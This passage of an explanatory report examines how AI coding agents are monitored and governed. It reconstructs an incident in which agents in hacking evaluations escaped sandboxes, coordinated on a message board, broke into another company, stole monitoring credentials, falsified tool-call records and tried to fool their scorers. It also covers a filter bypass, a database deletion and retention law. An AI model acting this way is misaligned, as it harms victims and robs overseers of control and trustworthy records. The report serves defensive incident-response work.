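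OpenAI also failed to get information to the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it in June. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. They approved or accepted a restart that treated the Artifactory takeover as a software weakness, although agents had also been teaching one another how to exploit it. The company needed a place where someone handling the July outage would find the May and June observations, which more logging would not have provided.

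In June, the responders largely understood what was happening but failed to act on it. They had identified the source of the traffic, the evaluation and the improvised message board, and they let the run continue. That may have been routine if hundreds of similar alerts from hacking evaluations had turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI doesn't say how many had. Still, pausing an internal test is usually far less disruptive than taking a company's shop offline, so the staff could have reasonably accepted many unnecessary pauses.

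These four failures call for different remedies, so a team reviewing an incident should ask, for each missed warning, whether a record existed, whether someone understood it, whether that person told the people in charge, and how those people responded. OpenAI's incident included all four failures, but the most damaging ones happened after the data had been collected.

### The alert of 19 July

The alert that led OpenAI to intervene came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned damage to OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Several of the most serious acts happened in between:

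| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account |
| 17:11 | OpenAI's timeline records the deletion of workloads that agents had created |
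| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |

A count of detected incidents would include 19 July as a success, although the response came too late to protect the secrets. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its reasoning monitor finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. If the same deadlines had applied to this alert, staff would have paused the activity by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

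OpenAI took another day to connect the alert with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's findings also included OpenAI's Artifactory host name and the same third-party account.

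Those credentials, the host name and the account linked two companies' records. Neither company could have made the connection from its own data alone, and sharing such details earlier might have saved several days. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July included no host names or account names that another company could have searched for.

Stopping the agents took even longer than identifying them. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. An inventory of running agents matters most during an incident, when responders need to confirm that every agent has stopped.

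### Hugging Face's detection and the weekend

Hugging Face first learned of the intrusion from its ordinary security telemetry. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the signals, and the connection between several of them exposed the compromise. The sorting worked in this case, although the same kind of sorting has produced mixed results in tests. Hugging Face gives no count of false alerts, so the case doesn't show how much work the system normally creates for analysts.

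According to OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Agents ran their first command on a server at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters (groups of machines managed together). Hugging Face did not cut off their access until Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure when the first warning appeared or when someone first read it. But it says it has improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". That wording suggests that a signal had waited over a weekend before reaching a responder. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Agents can run at night and on weekends, so testing the alerting system only during office hours gives a misleading idea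 of how quickly anyone will respond.

Some of the agents' later actions left code and build records. On 13 July they used a stolen key to change a private Hugging Face repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered a build job, which made a network connection to confirm that it was running. The pull request was later closed without a merge and its branch deleted, but OpenAI doesn't say who closed it. An audit log could have shown an unusual account or key, and the run history would contain the job. Deleting a branch soon after a suspicious run is also a warning sign. By then the agents had held administrator access for more than a day, so these records would have been more useful for investigating the intrusion than for stopping it.

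### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

After discovering the intrusion, Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had done. The models produced a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the job because the log was full of attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face's business is hosting openly available models, so it benefits from this story, but a security team should still try its analysis model on real attack logs before it needs the results.

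The fuller account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. In the replay that accompanies it, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, the total is 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. A daily breakdown appears in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
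| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from a sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source control |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

This total includes 4,914 actions (28%) from 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face server had disclosed data. On those days the agents were working partly in a sandbox that belonged to a customer of another company, so the total should not be read as the number of warnings that Hugging Face missed. Hugging Face assembled the list by matching the agent's own logs from that sandbox with records from its platform, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

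The investigation benefited because the attacker kept detailed logs and left them where investigators could get them. A careful human intruder would have deleted those logs, leaving Hugging Face's platform records as the main evidence, and investigators would probably have reconstructed far fewer of the attacker's actions.

### METR's findings from the agents' transcripts

Most of the timeline is based on OpenAI's statements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. The best outside check on the agents' behaviour comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who worked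 at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report.

The three investigators had about 1,300 session transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 that took part in the attack. Their findings support OpenAI's account of extensive coordination. The findings don't confirm when OpenAI's staff saw the alerts or how well they responded, because OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the agreed scope.

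Harmful sessions were also common enough in the ExploitGym evaluations that rarity doesn't excuse missing the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on these evaluations, so between 0.7% and 3.5% of them joined the attack. The rule in the earlier example would have had a precision of 39% to 77% among these sessions, compared with 0.9% in that example, where harmful sessions were much rarer. A rule applied to all of OpenAI's research would have been less precise, but the security team could have treated hacking evaluations as a separate, high-risk group.

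Hugging Face's logs contained the files that the agents copied, but only OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' reasons for copying them. Hugging Face inferred, broadly correctly, that the agents wanted to cheat in their evaluation. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible and wanted a way to fool the scorer into passing them.

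However, the transcripts were not entirely reliable. At least 96 of them, about 7%, showed clear evidence that an agent had falsified a tool call, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST". The cases found were small and obvious trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. Their preparations for the falsification also remained visible. But Wijk and colleagues know that their search missed some cases, and more extensive falsification would have been harder to find.

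This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts the researchers received, and assume that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors use another copy, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Until it is explained, it is safer to assume that an agent able to break out of its sandbox may also be able to falsify its trajectory.

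Records of program starts would help expose a false command if the company collected them outside the agent's control. Collecting them on the machine that contains the sandbox may not be enough. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, and on 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors.

### Elastic's detection rules

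After the incident, Elastic, which sells a SIEM and software that monitors individual machines, matched the reported stages of the attack to its existing detection rules. It claims that the rules cover "multiple stages" but explicitly doesn't claim complete coverage. Elastic worked from public reports and replayed the incident with mock data in a demonstration. It didn't run the rules on Hugging Face's records, so it could argue that certain rules should have matched but couldn't measure what they would have found.

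Comparing the rules with OpenAI's more detailed account of the intrusion gives a mixed result:

| What the agents did | Rule that Elastic recommends | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Made a server return its own credentials | Alert when a server starts an unexpected program | No match, because the server started no new program |
| Ran commands on servers | The same rule | Probably a match, if the company collected program starts there |
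| Read secrets stored in the clusters | Alert on unusual reads in the clusters' audit logs | Probably a match, if the company collected those logs |
| Exchanged commands and results with the servers | Alert on connections to unusual destinations | Partial, because much of this traffic went through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself |

Because of the first gap, a rule about program starts could not have helped for eleven and a half hours, while the agents were receiving confidential data but had not yet run a command. Two of Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board within half an hour of the first disclosure. An alert on the use of those credentials from an unfamiliar machine might have helped, and Elastic also recommends rules of this kind.

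A compromised server checked a dataset on Hugging Face's own site for new commands every five seconds. The destination looked normal, which is a familiar problem with permitted services, but such regular requests for the same file are a more promising clue. Elastic also recommends rules that look for activity started by an AI program. These would probably have found nothing on Hugging Face's servers, since the models ran elsewhere and the commands came from an ordinary data-processing program.

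Elastic is right that a company can detect much of this attack without a special theory of AI agents. Unexpected shells, mass reading of secrets and stolen credentials were warning signs long before 2026. But Elastic doesn't publish how often its rules flag harmless work on similar servers, which build containers, read secrets and start programs all day. Even with every rule on Elastic's list enabled, a company also needs someone to read the alerts, including on weekends.

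### The Medicare portal and the September training run

In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least a month later. Too little is public to tell whether OpenAI lacked a record of the access or had one that no one read. A company that kept firewall logs for 30 days, as in the earlier example, would have had no entries from June left to investigate by August.

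On 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name lookups and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and made the case public within five days. Such a filter controls only the connections that depend on the lookups it sees, so security teams need a separate record of connections to detect an agent that bypasses it.

### How far the case applies to ordinary companies

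The agents were more dangerous because OpenAI ran them under unusual conditions. It had asked them to hack, removed some safeguards and given them a very long time to work, and at least 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents mainly responsible used a research model, trained for persistence, that OpenAI never meant to release. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore not a useful guide to how often a developer's coding agent will break into another company.

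The hacking task also made OpenAI's alerts harder to interpret. If Marta's agent swept the company's network while fixing an invoice export, the analyst would have no reason to think the sweep was part of the job. But few companies have specialists like OpenAI's, and many have nobody on call, so even a clear alert that arrives on Saturday may wait until Monday.

Hugging Face is more like an ordinary company, at least as a target. It detected the intrusion from signals that a human attacker could also have caused, before it knew which model or company was responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the speed and autonomy were new, but the protective measures are old: isolating whatever executes code, limiting credentials, and watching the accounts that programs use. That is a fair reading of Hugging Face's side, but it leaves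 out the hardest part of OpenAI's, where staff had to decide whether their own agents were following instructions.

One incident also can't show how often such monitoring fails. This one became public because it caused serious damage at another company, while an alert that stops an agent after five minutes rarely leads to a published report. But the breakdowns at OpenAI could happen at any company, even without an advanced model. A shared credential can hide who did what, a team can notice something odd and tell nobody in charge, and an on-call engineer can find a plausible explanation and let the job run.

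## Using the records to set rules and hold people accountable

An on-call analyst can act on an alert with more confidence if the company has already decided what each agent may do and who may stop it. Those decisions also determine which records the company must keep and for how long.

### From a policy sentence to a checkable rule

To be checkable against records, a rule must be more specific than "agents must behave responsibly". It needs to specify the agents and the act it covers, any exceptions, the record that would show the act, and what a missing record means. If nobody knows whether the log is complete, a search that finds no breach proves little, so the check needs "unknown" as a possible result alongside "breach" and "no breach".

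Marta's company has a rule that no agent may merge its own change. Once agents have their own accounts, an analyst can check each merge in the source-control audit log by comparing the account that opened the pull request with the account that merged it. If both belong to the same agent, that agent broke the rule. To conclude that no agent broke it, the analyst also has to find a merge entry for every change on the main branch. A change without an entry counts as unknown, and so does any merge under Marta's account if her agent can still use her login. The company should also decide whether one agent may merge another's change, because the current wording allows it.

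A second policy, that no agent may send the company's code to outsiders, needs a narrower rule. The company could require agents to run in containers that route all traffic through the proxy, and to contact only hosts on the allow list. A successful connection to any other host then breaks the rule, and a complete proxy log with no such connections confirms that agents followed it. An agent could still violate the policy, though, by pushing code to a stranger's repository on a permitted service.

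Existing records can't show whether agents followed a third policy, that they may use customer data only for the task they were given. A database log may show that Marta's agent read the customer table, but not whether fixing the invoice bug required it. The agent's trajectory would include her instruction, but someone would still have to judge what the task needed. The company can add a rule that agents may read the customer database only while an approved ticket names the agent and the database. The ticket system and the database log can show whether agents followed that rule. But an agent with a valid ticket could still misuse the data, so the company should report the original policy as unchecked.

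### A written scope for each agent

An act can be harmful without breaking any rule. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had asked for the booking but hadn't approved this way of getting it. If a company's agent did something similar, its owner could fairly say that nobody had prohibited it.

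Broad permissions create the same problem. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that deleted a production database and its backups in May after running into mismatched credentials. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Judged by that permission alone, the agent broke no rule when it deleted the data.

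The scope also affects what counts as an incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents in October. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* adds that the practices cover significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed and that could undermine controls, policies or human oversight. They exclude actions caused by planted instructions. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objects that investigators rarely know an agent's intent when an incident begins. A company can avoid this problem by first judging the act against the written scope and then looking for the cause.

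A scope for Marta's agent could fit on half a page:

| Part of the scope | Marta's agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Bug fixes in the invoice service |
| May do without asking | Read the repository, run tests, push to its own branches, open pull requests |
| Needs an explicit instruction | Update a library, send files to anyone outside the company |
| Must never do | Merge, edit build definitions, open private keys, delete logs |
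| Version and validity | Version 3, valid from 3 September to 31 December |

This scope permits the upload of build logs that Marta requested on Tuesday but makes the identical upload on Wednesday a breach. Proving the breach still requires a record of her instructions.

The version matters because an analyst has to judge an act by the rules in force when it happened. Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer* proposes a stricter form, in which a signed token permits one action and specifies its parameters, the agent, the duration and the policy version. For acts that the scope doesn't mention, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six national cyber agencies, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

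Such referrals should be rare. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that frequent requests teach users to click "allow" without thinking. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands supports the warning.

### Ownership and the authority to stop

Every agent needs one named owner, with a deputy to cover holidays. The owner keeps the agent's scope up to date and answers for what it does. Marta owns the agent on her machine, while an agent that serves a whole department should belong to the manager who decided to run it. A team mailbox can't be an owner because nobody in particular has to reply. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, recommends flagging an agent as soon as its owner leaves the organisation. The company can do this by comparing its agent inventory with its staff list every night.

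The on-call security analyst, who reads the alerts at all hours, should be able to stop any agent without asking its owner or a manager. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He is discussing attackers' agents, but the same delay can occur when a company needs to stop its own. Stopping a coding agent by mistake usually wastes a few hours of work. If customers depend on an agent, the company should agree in advance on a smaller step, such as removing the agent's write access.

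The owner shouldn't decide alone whether the agent can resume, because the owner wants the work finished. At Marta's company, the head of security could decide after hearing from her. Before deciding, the head of security should know what caused the problem, confirm that someone has replaced any exposed credentials, and read earlier alerts about the same agent. OpenAI's leaders accepted a restart in July without knowing about the agents' message board.

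### Preserving evidence during a response

When an agent isn't causing immediate damage, the analyst should collect evidence before revoking credentials or deleting machines:

1. Note the time and the alert, and put one person in charge.
2. Disconnect the agent's machine or container from the network and pause it, without shutting it down. Pausing only the harness leaves the programs it started running.
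3. Copy the evidence that will disappear first, such as memory, the list of running programs, open connections and temporary files. Then copy the trajectory, export the source-control, pipeline and network logs, and suspend their scheduled deletion.
4. Compute a fingerprint of each copy, so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed. Record who made it and how far each system's clock was off.
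5. List every credential the agent could read, revoke each one, and test that it no longer works.
6. Rebuild or delete the affected machines, and tell anyone outside the company whose systems or data the agent reached.

Shutting down a machine erases its memory, and cancelling a job on a rented runner usually destroys the runner. Some records also expire quickly, such as GitHub's list of agent sessions, which goes back only 24 hours. Before revoking a token, the analyst should copy its ID, permissions and last use, because the service may stop displaying them afterwards.

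According to Lebanon24, the October practices also call for trusted timestamps and records of actions the agent attempted but a control blocked. Blocked attempts can be the clearest evidence of what an agent was trying to do. The BeyondTrust expert adds that only the service that issued a key can cancel it, and that the account holder who has to request this may not know the key has leaked. The list of credentials should therefore name each one's issuer and account holder.

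If the agent is sending data out, deleting files or collecting more credentials, containment must come first. The analyst should immediately cut the connection or revoke the token, note the time and the token's ID, and accept that some evidence may be lost. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents read hundreds of secrets less than three hours after the alert. Copying memory for an hour would have taken more than a third of that time. Attackers' agents can be even faster, and in December CISA called for quicker containment of such intrusions (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

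Disconnecting the machine from the network is usually the best first step because it limits the damage and leaves the machine's memory intact. It doesn't stop an agent running in a vendor's cloud or anyone using a token that has already been copied elsewhere. In those cases, the analyst has to revoke the credentials.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The relevant texts are *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) and *Article 26* (European Commission).

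| Article | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The high-risk system itself | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, give oversight to competent people with authority, and suspend use if the system may present a risk as the Act defines it |

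Six months can be 184 days, so a setting of 180 days would be slightly too short. A company can't meet Article 12 with firewall logs alone, because the AI system itself has to be able to record events.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the original date for them was 2 August 2026.

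Most coding agents fall outside these categories. Marta's agent repairs invoice software, so the logging duties almost certainly don't cover it. They probably would cover it if her company used the same product to rank job applicants, because the classification depends largely on the use. Other laws apply whether an agent or a person does the work. In the EU, these include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, for financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

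### What official guidance recommends

NIST's 2026 work on agents is advisory, and much of it is unfinished. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. More than 600 responses led to ten design tenets in October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these tenets, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, temporary and revocable access, and a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that the project is still collecting comments.

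NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but lists neither as published. (The new titles follow a September executive order that told US agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".) NIST's blog post is more immediately useful because it criticises the arrangement Marta uses, in which an agent runs under its user's local account.

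The six-agency guide from May recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent that isn't in it. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and having a person approve any request to delete them. It gives the example of an update agent that obeys a malicious insider's request to "clean up the firewall logs". The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing payment software hardly qualifies, so a company that uses agents for it should record who accepted the risk.

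Later advice is similar. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for explicit limits on agents and a way to halt them. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August.

The October practices for rogue agents are mainly for organisations that train highly capable agents or evaluate them on long tasks. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Voluntary practices can't oblige an agent's operator to share its logs with a company the agent has attacked, so the victim may have to rely on its own records.

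### How long to keep the records

Suppose Marta's company has 500 developers and runs 1,000 agent sessions a day. With the following invented volumes, it could estimate its storage needs before compression:

| Record | Assumed daily volume | 30 days | Six months (184 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-control and pipeline audit logs | 100,000 entries of 1 KB: 0.1 GB | 3 GB | 18 GB |
| Firewall and DNS logs | 10 million entries of 200 bytes: 2 GB | 60 GB | 370 GB |
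| Program starts and connections | 20,000 entries of 1 KB on each of 500 machines: 10 GB | 300 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Trajectories, each stored once | 1,000 sessions of 0.8 MB: 0.8 GB | 24 GB | 150 GB |
| Every decrypted model request | 1,000 sessions of 16 MB: 16 GB | 480 GB | 2.9 TB |

The first four kinds of record come to about 2.4 TB over six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping them searchable in a SIEM costs more, so the company could keep the last 30 days there and the rest in cheaper storage. Storing every decrypted request would more than double the total and add little information, because most of that data is the same conversation sent again.

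The volume of records will vary with how much the agents do. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from 132,000 prompts over four weeks, or nearly ten per prompt, according to Lebanon24. A company should measure its own volume for a week before it buys storage.

A 30-day limit on keeping records is too short for incidents that come to light slowly, such as the Medicare case. The first file that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory was 90 days old when the alert arrived on 19 July, so a 90-day limit would have begun deleting the earliest evidence just as responders needed it. A six-month limit would have kept that evidence for about three more months. Even six months may be too short, because these comparisons include only incidents that someone discovered.

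### Employees' privacy

These records also reveal how Marta herself works. Program start times show when she begins each morning, and her prompts show what she doesn't know how to do.

Secure Privacy considers logs of AI decisions about individuals likely to be personal data under the GDPR. Entries under Marta's name are almost certainly personal data too. The GDPR requires a company to specify why it collects such data and to limit how long it keeps the data. Marta's company could define the purpose as detecting and investigating breaches by agents, and rule out using the records in performance reviews. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

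Analysts can do most of their work without reading prompts or decrypted traffic. The company could encrypt both, require a case number and a second person's approval to open them, and log every access. Deleting prompts after 30 days would protect employees better, but the company would lose the instructions behind any incident discovered later. Keeping prompts for six months with restricted access is a reasonable compromise if the company enforces both limits.

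Article 26 will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It doesn't cover monitoring an ordinary coding agent, but national employment law may. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. The company should therefore check its consultation duties before it switches the monitoring on. It should also be careful with any model that rates developers from these records. Such a model could be a high-risk system even if the coding agents aren't, because Annex III covers employment.

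Giving agents their own accounts also helps here, because an analyst can search the agent's activity without searching Marta's. If Marta and the agent share a login, the company shouldn't discipline her solely because an entry appears under her name.

### Measures of whether governance works

| Measure | How it can look good while control is poor | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with an owner | The company counts only agents it knows about, or one manager "owns" 400 | Divide by the estimated total, and ask a sample of owners what their agents do |
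| Share of agent changes attributed to a session and a person | The company counts only changes that already name an agent | Plant changes of known origin and count how many the analysts trace correctly |
| Time to stop an agent | The clock starts when an analyst opens the alert, and the median omits agents that nobody stopped | Count the share of planted events in which everything stops within a fixed time of the act |

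A result can depend heavily on its denominator. If 190 of a company's 200 known agents have an owner, it can report 95%. But if it estimates that 300 agents are running, the share with a known owner is only 63%. Similarly, tracing 980 of 1,000 declared agent changes gives 98%, but the share falls to 65% if agents made another 500 changes that nobody attributed to them.

The time it takes to stop an agent also depends on what counts as stopped. Closing the agent's harness takes seconds, but a program it started may keep running and its token may still work. For example, OpenAI's first shutdown after the July attack missed a version of the model that was still in use.

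The BeyondTrust expert suggests measuring how quickly a company can list every credential an agent could use. An analyst can test this by picking an agent at random and timing how long the list takes to compile. An analyst who only copies the inventory will get a good result but may miss credentials. For Marta's agent, the inventory lists only her login, but the agent can also read any unprotected key in her home folder.
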